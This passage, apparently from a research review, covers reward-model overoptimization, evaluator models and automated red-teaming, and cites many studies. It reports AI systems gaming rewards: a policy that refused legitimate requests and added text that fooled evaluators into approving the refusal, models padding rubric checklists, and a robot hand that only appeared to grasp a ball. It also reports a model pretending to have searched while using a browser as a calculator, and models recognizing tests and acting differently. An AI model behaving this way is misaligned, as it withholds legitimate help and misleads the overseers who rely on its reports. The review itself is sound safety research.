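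*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that as a model was optimized against a reward model, people found its summaries better at first and then worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is the closest the field has to a closed-loop test, but it requires new human judgments at every stage.

### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of collecting human judgments by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score during optimization.

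The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α reflects how much optimization initially increases true reward, and β reflects how quickly errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

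With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. At 60,000 samples the gain is still 0.93, so best-of-n sampling loses little by overshooting the peak. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL divergences, so the drop matters more for it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, and the larger did not overoptimize more than the smaller.

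The optimizer's curse can't explain why the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues derive the same correction that halved the scores in the photograph example, and under that correction the true reward still rises with the score, but more slowly. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training range. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy can learn to reward length without limit.

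The brain studies measured the target directly, but here the gold standard was itself a model. In one example from the paper, the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" when it gave 10 answers. The top answer out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge. As the policy (the language model being optimized) moves away from ordinary answers, the gold model may be extrapolating too. The experiment therefore measures how a small model's scores diverge from a large model's, and human ratings might start to fall earlier or later than the gold scores did.

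### What newer reward models show

Since 2022, the same pattern has appeared in newer methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's choices between answers as the gold standard. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these methods can overoptimize before finishing one pass through the training data.

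Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. In a simplified theoretical model, they also proved that

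gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A looser limit gains nothing, because the data can't tell the policy where to go.

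The measured peaks grew with √(log M), as the theory predicts (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy, compared with 0.803 for √M). For that proxy, log M fitted just as well, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons.

The bound levels off but does not fall. To prove that a policy can come close to it, Aouad and colleagues use a reward model whose score equals the expected true reward given the data. Such a score is calibrated for every answer, including atypical ones, and optimizing it can't lower the true reward on average. Real reward models lack this property far from their training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found this in three leading models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*.

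Bukharin's team trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly, much like the controversial stimuli that separate two encoding models. People then compared these answers with ordinary ones and disagreed with the targeted reward model's ranking in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, and another to answers with gibberish in the middle. Ordinary training produced such failures much less often. When the team trained a policy for three times the best number of steps, people disagreed with the rankings in 18% to 24% of cases.

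The result also matters for the choice of gold standard. Bukharin and colleagues also use Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the reward model with the 83% figure, as the gold standard in their simulated experiments. Aouad and colleagues use a version built on Llama 3.3. Both choices are defensible, since a large reward model is probably much more reliable than a small one on most answers. But a policy that drifts far enough may score well on both the proxy and the gold model while people like its answers less.

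A few recent studies do measure the target. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used language models' evaluations as the reward for solving school mathematics problems with known answers. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robots on a visual reward and checked the outcomes against the simulator's state. The robots succeeded at the task more often, but one kind of failure also became more common, which a single average of true performance would not have shown.

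A reward model's benchmark accuracy does not fully predict how well it works in reinforcement learning, just as an encoding model's accuracy was not enough to predict control in the macaque experiments. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model worked for best-of-n sampling, but that for reinforcement learning it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models. One reason accuracy is not enough, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmarks test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, whereas during training it scores only what the current policy generates.

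### The KL penalty as a naturalness constraint

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a known formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength b:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r̂(y)/b)

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, so an answer that was very improbable at first needs a very high score to become common.

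To compare this with the constraints on images, describe each answer by a list of features x. Suppose that the features of the original model's answers follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance S, and that the reward is a weighted sum, w·x. Multiplying the Gaussian by exp(w·x/b) gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and the mean

μ + Sw/b

If the features are uncorrelated, feature i shifts by its variance times its weight, divided by b. A feature that varies little in ordinary answers therefore shifts little, even if its weight is badly wrong. For the two-feature encoding model with learned weights of (1, 3), the shift would be (1, 0.03)/b, in the same direction as the step limited by natural variation.

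The agreement is exact because moving the mean by δ produces a KL divergence of ½ δᵀS⁻¹δ, which is half the squared length of the step measured in natural standard deviations. In this simple case, the KL penalty therefore does exactly what blurring and image generators approximate.

In Gao's experiments, however, an explicit KL penalty had the same effect as stopping sooner and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. One plausible reason is that the training algorithm already limited how far each update could move the policy from its previous version. In the linear case, small steps with a KL limit also point along Sw, so an extra penalty would change how far the policy moves but not its direction.

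The analogy also depends on which distribution S describes. For an encoding model, the constraint keeps images near the photographs used for fitting. The KL penalty keeps answers near those of the original policy, which may differ from the answers that people compared. If they differ, a feature can vary widely in the policy's answers but hardly at all in the reward model's training data, and the penalty will not damp it. This may partly explain why a shared model family matters in *RewardBench 2*.

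### A reward that rises and then falls

The linear case can't reproduce the main finding of 2022, that the true reward rises and then falls. If the true reward is also linear, with weights v, the true gain is vᵀSw/b. As the penalty weakens, the gain either grows without bound or is negative from the start.

A little curvature in the true reward is enough to change that. Let x be the length of an answer in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that the true reward is x − x²/4, so that extra length helps up to a point. The straight line that best fits this reward across ordinary answers is r̂ = x, and it correlates with the true reward at 0.94. Optimizing it under a KL penalty moves the average length to m = 1/b. The predicted gain is m, but the true gain is m − m²/4. Since the KL divergence is m²/2, this can be written as

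R(d) = d(1.41 − 0.5d)

which has the same form as Gao's best-of-n curve. The gain peaks at 1 when answers are two standard deviations longer than average and is back to zero at four. The KL penalty can't prevent this, because length is a feature that varies a great deal in ordinary answers. The penalty only determines where on the curve the policy stops.

Errors matter more as the penalty weakens. If the score is the true reward plus an error e, the best policy contains a factor of exp(e/b). With b = 1, an error of 2 makes an answer about 7 times as probable as it should be relative to an answer without error. Weakening the penalty to b = 0.2 raises that factor to about 22,000.

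### Rare answers with enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case in which the KL penalty fails completely. This happens when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are rare but much more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

Suppose that the chance of a score above t is 1/t², entirely because of errors in the reward model. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers and average 2,000. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 20, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Scores above a million average 2 million, so a policy that produces them once in 100,000 answers also gains about 20, at a KL divergence of only 0.00015. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence and without improving its answers.

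An image generator or a tight limit on how much a stimulus may change restricts every stimulus, while the KL penalty restricts only the distribution of answers, so the policy can still give a terrible answer if it does so rarely enough. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit.

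Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for ordinary generated text looked roughly Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 for a gain of about 0.02. This is decent evidence that those two reward models were safe from this failure. The tests did not check the independence assumption, which the length example violates and which Kwa and colleagues consider unrealistic. A developer can also rule out the extreme case by capping the reward, although a capped reward can still be wrong.

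### Ensembles

Averaging several reward models should reduce the errors peculiar to each, as with the four networks in the mouse experiments. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each, giving 25 for each task and model size. On the two tasks with human preference data, the 25 models' accuracy on held-out comparisons varied by less than one percentage point. But after a policy had been optimized against one reward model, the others often scored the policy's outputs differently, especially those built from a different pretrained model.

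Ensembles helped with best-of-n sampling of summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Pretraining several models is expensive, however, so most developers would build an ensemble from one pretrained model.

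Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%, both when the ensemble supplied the reward and when three of its members did so individually. Summaries doubled in length. Similarly, in the mathematics experiment with language models as evaluators, using several evaluators made training smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

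Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be if the policy were optimized against the average of all the reward models the training procedure could produce. With n models, the gap shrinks as 1/√n. If that average is biased, adding models only makes the policy reach the biased result more reliably.

### Robust training

Adversarial training, which made the largest difference to control in the macaque experiments, also improved reward models. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the misleading answers their search had found to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer, and retrained the model. After two rounds, the search no longer found failures. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual.

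Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. In the simulated experiment, the peak gold score was also only slightly higher than with ordinary training. The main benefit was that the policy did not deteriorate after that peak. The procedure used about three times as much compute as ordinary training, and adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse.

The method finds failures by comparing two reward models, so it misses any that both share. Adversarial training of image networks penalizes sensitivity to every small change, whereas this method trains the reward model on particular bad answers and does not guarantee that the model will handle others.

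*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training. Policies trained on the resulting reward models drifted less from the original model, and their answers did better when judged by a language model. The evidence for robust training is fairly consistent, but most of it comes from evaluations by other models.

### Retraining on optimized outputs

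Cowley's team left open whether an encoding model retrained on its own optimized images would overpredict less on the next set. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) answered the equivalent question for reward models, though only in simulation, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and optimized the policy again. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the comparisons in place of people.

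The reward models became harder to exploit, and the gold score rose. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest, perhaps because training on only the latest can undo earlier corrections and let the policy exploit old errors again. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method tested.

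Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from additional rounds. Under their reinforcement learning formula, if α and β stay the same, splitting the optimization into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The α term does not change, so retraining of this kind would reduce only the errors that come from drifting too far and would leave the ordinary optimizer's curse in place.

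Wolf and colleagues used a small policy, with 410 million parameters, and a gold model whose judgments stayed consistent. New comparisons from people would be noisier, and people's errors in judgment would enter the training data in every round.

### Stopping when people stop preferring the answers

If the true reward rises and then falls as optimization increases, a developer can try to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a peak must exist under certain conditions, and offers a way to tune how hard to select among sampled answers. The method did better than ordinary best-of-n sampling in the paper's experiments, but someone has to know the true reward well enough to find the peak.

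*Learning to summarize from human feedback* shows that human judgments can reveal when optimizing against a reward model has made the policy worse, but many judgments are needed. Measuring how often people prefer one version of a model to another, with a margin of error of two percentage points, takes about 2,400 independent comparisons for each version tested. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that human evaluation is also too slow to guide training as it runs, and uses GPT-4o instead. GPT-4o is also a surrogate, but the policy has not been optimized against it.

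Stopping early also can't raise the peak gain. In the length example, a developer who stops at the best moment gets a gain of 1, and only a better reward model could improve on that. Fresh judgments are probably most valuable as a check on the other remedies, since they can expose errors that every reward model in an ensemble shares.

### People are harder to measure than neurons

Experimenters can estimate a neuron's average firing rate more precisely by repeating a picture, but human preferences vary partly because people disagree. In the summarization study, two people comparing the same summaries agreed 66.9% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match a single person's choice at most about 79% of the time.

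We can't tell from that figure whether people were careless or wanted different things. If they were careless, averaging more judgments would help, as it does for spikes. If half of them want short answers and half want long ones, the average is a preference for medium-length answers that perhaps nobody holds. Someone has to decide whose judgments count before there is a target to measure.

Optimization can also affect the measurement. A neuron may adapt to a picture, but its spike count is still what the experimenter wanted to know. By contrast, a person's verdict is only evidence of what they would think after careful consideration, and an answer can earn approval by seeming better than it is. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people who approved it honestly judged what they saw, so asking more people to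 watch the same footage would not have exposed the problem. A sensor on the ball would have revealed it, but there is no equivalent sensor for most of what people ask of a language model.

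## Evaluator models and automated red-teaming

An evaluator model grades or classifies another model's outputs. It is usually a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions, though some evaluators are small classifiers trained for one job, such as spotting harmful text. Developers use evaluators to compare models, pick the best of several answers and supply rewards during training. In automated red-teaming, one model searches for inputs that make another misbehave, and an evaluator checks whether they worked.

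In each case the evaluator is a surrogate for a careful person's judgment. It mostly grades ordinary outputs when developers compare finished models, but in the other uses it grades outputs that a search has kept because the evaluator rated them highly.

### Agreement on ordinary outputs

To check an evaluator, researchers have people grade a sample of outputs and count how often the evaluator gives the same grade. This count can mislead when one grade is much more common than the other. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight evaluators with one person's labels on 1,040 responses to harmful requests. The person labeled only 48 responses as harmful, so an evaluator that called everything harmless would have agreed 95.4% of the time, more often than OpenAI's moderation classifier, which agreed 92.3% of the time.

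Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. Perfect agreement gives 1, and calling everything harmless gives 0. The moderation classifier scored 0.21, and the best of the eight, GPT-4o with explicit criteria for harm, scored 0.81.

Even a high kappa measures agreement only on outputs like those in the sample. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on 500 ordinary answers to reasoning questions, then gave the same evaluators very short responses that contained no answer. The evaluators could see the correct answer each time.

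| Evaluator | Kappa with people on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained by the team | 0.90 | 0.1% |

Kappa barely predicts the failure. The larger of the two Qwen models scored 0.08 higher on kappa but accepted five times as many empty responses.

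The team discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and produced only empty openings, because the evaluator rewarded them. In a fix similar to the adversarial training of reward models, the team added 20,000 examples of empty openings, labeled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. This nearly eliminated the failure, including for empty responses that were not in the training data, and did not reduce the evaluator's agreement with people.

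### Choosing among answers

Picking the best answer to a question requires an ability that overall agreement barely measures. Some questions get good answers from almost every model and others get poor ones, so an evaluator can achieve a decent correlation just by telling easy questions from hard ones. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Choosing the top-scoring answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect chooser would have achieved. (The reference scores came with the dataset and may not be direct human ratings.)

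Coarse scoring was part of the problem, since two answers to the same question received identical scores two thirds of the time. GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible improvement when it scored each answer alone, and 61% when it compared the same pairs directly. Some of those pairs were very easy to judge, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a model transcribe images of tables and revise each transcription seven times using an evaluator's feedback. Kim then used a formula to score every version against the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1. For 476 financial tables, the best version scored on average 0.019 higher than the first, but the version the evaluator rated highest scored 0.006 to 0.018 lower than the first, depending on how Kim broke ties. On a second set of 272 tables,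 the evaluator's choices achieved 20% to 28% of the possible gain.

Even an unbiased evaluator can favor revisions that make answers worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a system that keeps only the revisions that score better than the original. Suppose a revision makes an answer worse by 1 point, and the scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of such revisions will still seem to help. Among those, the error averages 1.53 points, so the system records an average gain of 0.53 points even though the answers got 1 point worse.

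An evaluator can also rank outputs correctly but exaggerate the differences between them, as several encoding models did. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared an evaluator with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the evaluator's average gap between the raw and the improved code was 2.8 times as large as the human's. With only one human rater, it isn't clear which of the two misjudged the gap.

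### Training against an evaluator

Training a model on an evaluator's verdicts selects much more strongly for answers the evaluator wrongly accepts than choosing among a few answers does. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small language model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The model had to answer without working through the steps, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the acceptance rate did not inflate.

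If a is the share of answers that are correct, F the share of wrong answers the evaluator accepts and M the share of correct answers it rejects, then

acceptance rate − a = (1 − a)F − aM

If a model's true accuracy is a, the evaluator can't overstate it by more than 1 − a. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 percentage points, and the measured overstatement was 74. When the models could reason step by step, they got 76% to 88% of the problems right, and the overstatement fell to between 9 and 13 points. An evaluator can therefore overstate accuracy the most on tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

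Open-ended requests, unlike mathematics problems, have no set answers to check against. For these requests, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a large model as the gold standard and trained smaller evaluators to reproduce its grades. Two evaluators of the same size agreed with the gold model almost equally well on ordinary outputs (0.86 and 0.85 on a measure similar to kappa), but only the first had also learned from the gold model's written reasoning. Policies trained against the second evaluator earned top grades from it but did poorly with the gold model, while policies trained against the first eventually earned high grades from both.

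When the researchers read the outputs behind this apparent success, they found more than 100 examples in which one policy had declined a legitimate request and added text that misled the evaluators into approving the refusal. The same policy beat its comparison model about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. This result placed the policy, which has 8 billion parameters, above Gemini 2.5. Both larger evaluators thus shared the small evaluator's weaknesses.

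An evaluator can apply its instructions correctly and still fail because the instructions are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on checklists of what a good medical answer should contain. Evaluators that used the checklists preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklists, evaluators of the same class preferred the original model on 78.4%. The training had added the listed items but made the answers worse in ways the checklists didn't cover, such as relevance and conciseness.

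Few studies have had people judge outputs produced by this kind of training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 comparisons between a trained model and another model. The majority verdict of three evaluator models matched the experts' majority verdict 69.2% of the time (±9 points), with a kappa of 0.30. The evaluators were also stricter than the experts about whether an answer satisfied a checklist item, so their errors on trained outputs don't always favor the trained model.

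### Can a poor generator be a good evaluator?

In the macaque experiments, some models that made poor stimuli could still predict which of another model's stimuli would work. Language models show a similar pattern on ordinary outputs. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had people mark each step of three models' solutions to hard mathematics problems, then had each model check its own steps. The models judged steps correctly more often than they had produced correct ones. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, so the difference reflects some ability to find errors.

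This advantage shrinks as the errors become harder to see. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as evaluators with 15 as generators and found that evaluators had more trouble rejecting the wrong answers of stronger generators. Weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, more often than strong ones do.

Optimization similarly led evaluators from two other model families to accept a larger share of wrong answers, although they had played no part in Zhou's training. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. When both of them and the original evaluator had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong answers still passed. If the three had made their errors independently, 47% would have passed, so their tendency to err together explains only a little of the failure. Mostly, each evaluator individually accepted too many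 wrong answers. A second model therefore helped less than in the macaque experiments, since a plausible but wrong calculation seems to mislead most evaluators.

The evaluator still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it was told to rework the problem while looking at the proposed answer. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. An evaluator that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so the rate at which it accepts wrong answers can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here.

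This remedy works only if the evaluator is a good generator. If it solved only 30% of the problems, the same limit would be 70%, which offers little protection. The method also needs an answer that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't work for essays or most advice.

### Harmless answers counted as failures

Red-teaming studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as harmful. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) notes that there are too many responses for people to review, so testers use the evaluator's verdicts as labels when they compute the rate. If the evaluator flags harmless answers, the rate will be too high.

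*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with the most human labels. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, kept the outputs that one evaluator had flagged as harmful, and collected human ratings for 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but it also reports that higher harmfulness ratings were rarer, which fits the counts.) On a balanced set of these outputs, where guessing would score 50%, four other evaluators scored between about 51% and 59%.

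Those scores make the evaluators look worse than they are, because the set contained only outputs that one evaluator had already judged harmful, rightly or wrongly. This excluded the many plain refusals that any evaluator gets right. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used a broader sample of 600 attempts and a system of three evaluators, which agreed with human labels 89.0% of the time. The system wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

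An evaluator with these error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts really succeed. The evaluator will flag about 76 of them, along with about 228 of the 9,900 harmless responses, so only a quarter of the flagged responses will be harmful. Repeated attempts make this worse, because many testers count a request as broken after a single flag. If the evaluator's errors were independent, 100 harmless responses to the same request would have a 90% chance of producing at least one false alarm. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

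Missed successes lower the reported success rate, while failures counted as successes raise it. With the leaderboard's error rates, the two kinds of error cancel when about 9% of attempts really succeed. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above. Reported rates are therefore most likely to overstate the success of attacks on well-defended models.

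Some disagreements concern what counts as harmful. Wan and colleagues found that one evaluator rated Llama-2 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while another rated Llama-3 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-2 (7.7% against 3.5%). Human labels showed little difference between the two models. The harmful responses that the first evaluator missed were mostly misinformation, and the second had flagged refusals that mentioned weapons. Human raters also need a definition of harm. Wan's annotator counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do harm, while the raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted compliance with a harmful request even when the content was useless. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and 13 used human annotation.

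### Weaknesses found on a stand-in

Some searches for weaknesses require access to a model's internals or a huge number of queries, so testers often use a smaller, open or earlier model as a surrogate for the deployed one. A weakness found this way may exist only in the surrogate, much as small image changes that affected one encoding model often had little effect on others.

How often a weakness in one evaluator carries over to another depends on the weakness. The empty responses tested by Zhao and colleagues fooled LLaMA3-70B 80.6% of the time but OpenAI's o1 only 6.0% of the time, so studying only the Llama model would have led someone to greatly overestimate the problem in o1. Zhou's convincing wrong answers, however, worked on every evaluator tested. Both studies concern weaknesses in evaluators rather than in deployed assistants, so they give only a rough idea of how red-teaming results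 transfer.

Testers who can query the deployed model can check in seconds whether an input found on the stand-in also works there. But rerunning those inputs can't reveal weaknesses that the stand-in lacks. For example, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to forecast how often new models would misbehave. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched in 1.7 cases per 100,000. After release, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about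 2.5-fold.

### Unnatural inputs and ordinary use

An input can cause a real failure in the deployed model and still reveal little about ordinary use, because nobody would type it except to cause that failure. Williams and colleagues tested how well selected inputs predict ordinary behavior by comparing their simulated conversations with prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehavior whose real frequency changed by at least half between models, the simulated conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the selected prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The selected prompts also came from real users, so the selection alone was enough to make them poor predictors.

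One possible reason is that a test set of past failures exaggerates how much safer new models are than old ones. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 1,000 of a million ordinary prompts, and 500 of those failures are shared. On a test made of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one half the time. The new model looks twice as safe, though both fail equally often on ordinary prompts.

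For GPT-5.4, forecasts from the simulated conversations were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model, though they were more accurate for behaviors whose frequency changed a lot. Evaluator models measured all the rates, before and after release, so an evaluator's consistent mistakes would not show up as forecasting errors.

The usual reply to complaints about unnatural inputs, that attackers can type whatever they like, is right. If a strange input makes the deployed model produce something that a person confirms is dangerous, the weakness is real, just as the strange evolved pictures really did drive face neurons. To show what an attacker could achieve, testers have to rule out a mistaken evaluator and a misleading surrogate, but they don't need a natural input.

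A single confirmed success proves that a model can fail. A search that finds nothing proves much less, since another search might succeed. Neither gives a failure rate in use, which needs natural inputs, or selected ones whose share of ordinary traffic is known. With that share, testers can correct for the selection:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of traffic of type i) × (failure rate on type i)

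Suppose one type of request makes up 0.1% of traffic and fails 2% of the time, while everything else fails once in 100,000. The overall failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. A tester who drew half the sample from the risky type and forgot to weight the results by share of traffic would report 1%, more than 300 times too high. That correction isn't possible for an input invented by a search, because it has no meaningful share of traffic.

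Natural samples, by contrast, miss rare failures. If a million ordinary conversations contain no failures, the true rate could still be about 3 per million, or 300 failures in the next 100 million conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives this difference in scale between testing and use as a reason why even representative tests miss failures that appear later. It proposes estimating how likely each query is to produce a failure, including queries that have not yet produced one, and extrapolating from the riskiest.

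Testers can also restrict the search itself. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) searched for harmless-looking instructions that led computer-using agents to cause damage, and three people checked runs that the evaluator flagged. This restriction works like a naturalness constraint on images. It finds failures that ordinary users could run into, but doesn't measure how often they will.

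### Models that recognize tests

Artificial inputs cause a further problem that has no real counterpart in neurons. A language model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. It might behave better than usual, or worse because it infers that its actions won't have consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores measure what the models can recognize, not how often they consider the question unprompted. The ratings also depended partly on which model had written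 the transcript, which explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations.

The contrast was starker in OpenAI's data, where Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use. Models may recognize tests more often than they write that they do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale.

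A model may recognize a test without behaving differently. However, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which safety-related behavior changed when researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test. A good result on an easily recognized test is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on ordinary conversations.

The simulated conversations largely avoided the problem, with recognition rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. In coding tasks, where a simulation also has to imitate files and tools, Williams's team gave the simulator a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. A model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. Worst-case tests are harder to disguise this way because the inputs a search finds are often unlike ordinary traffic.
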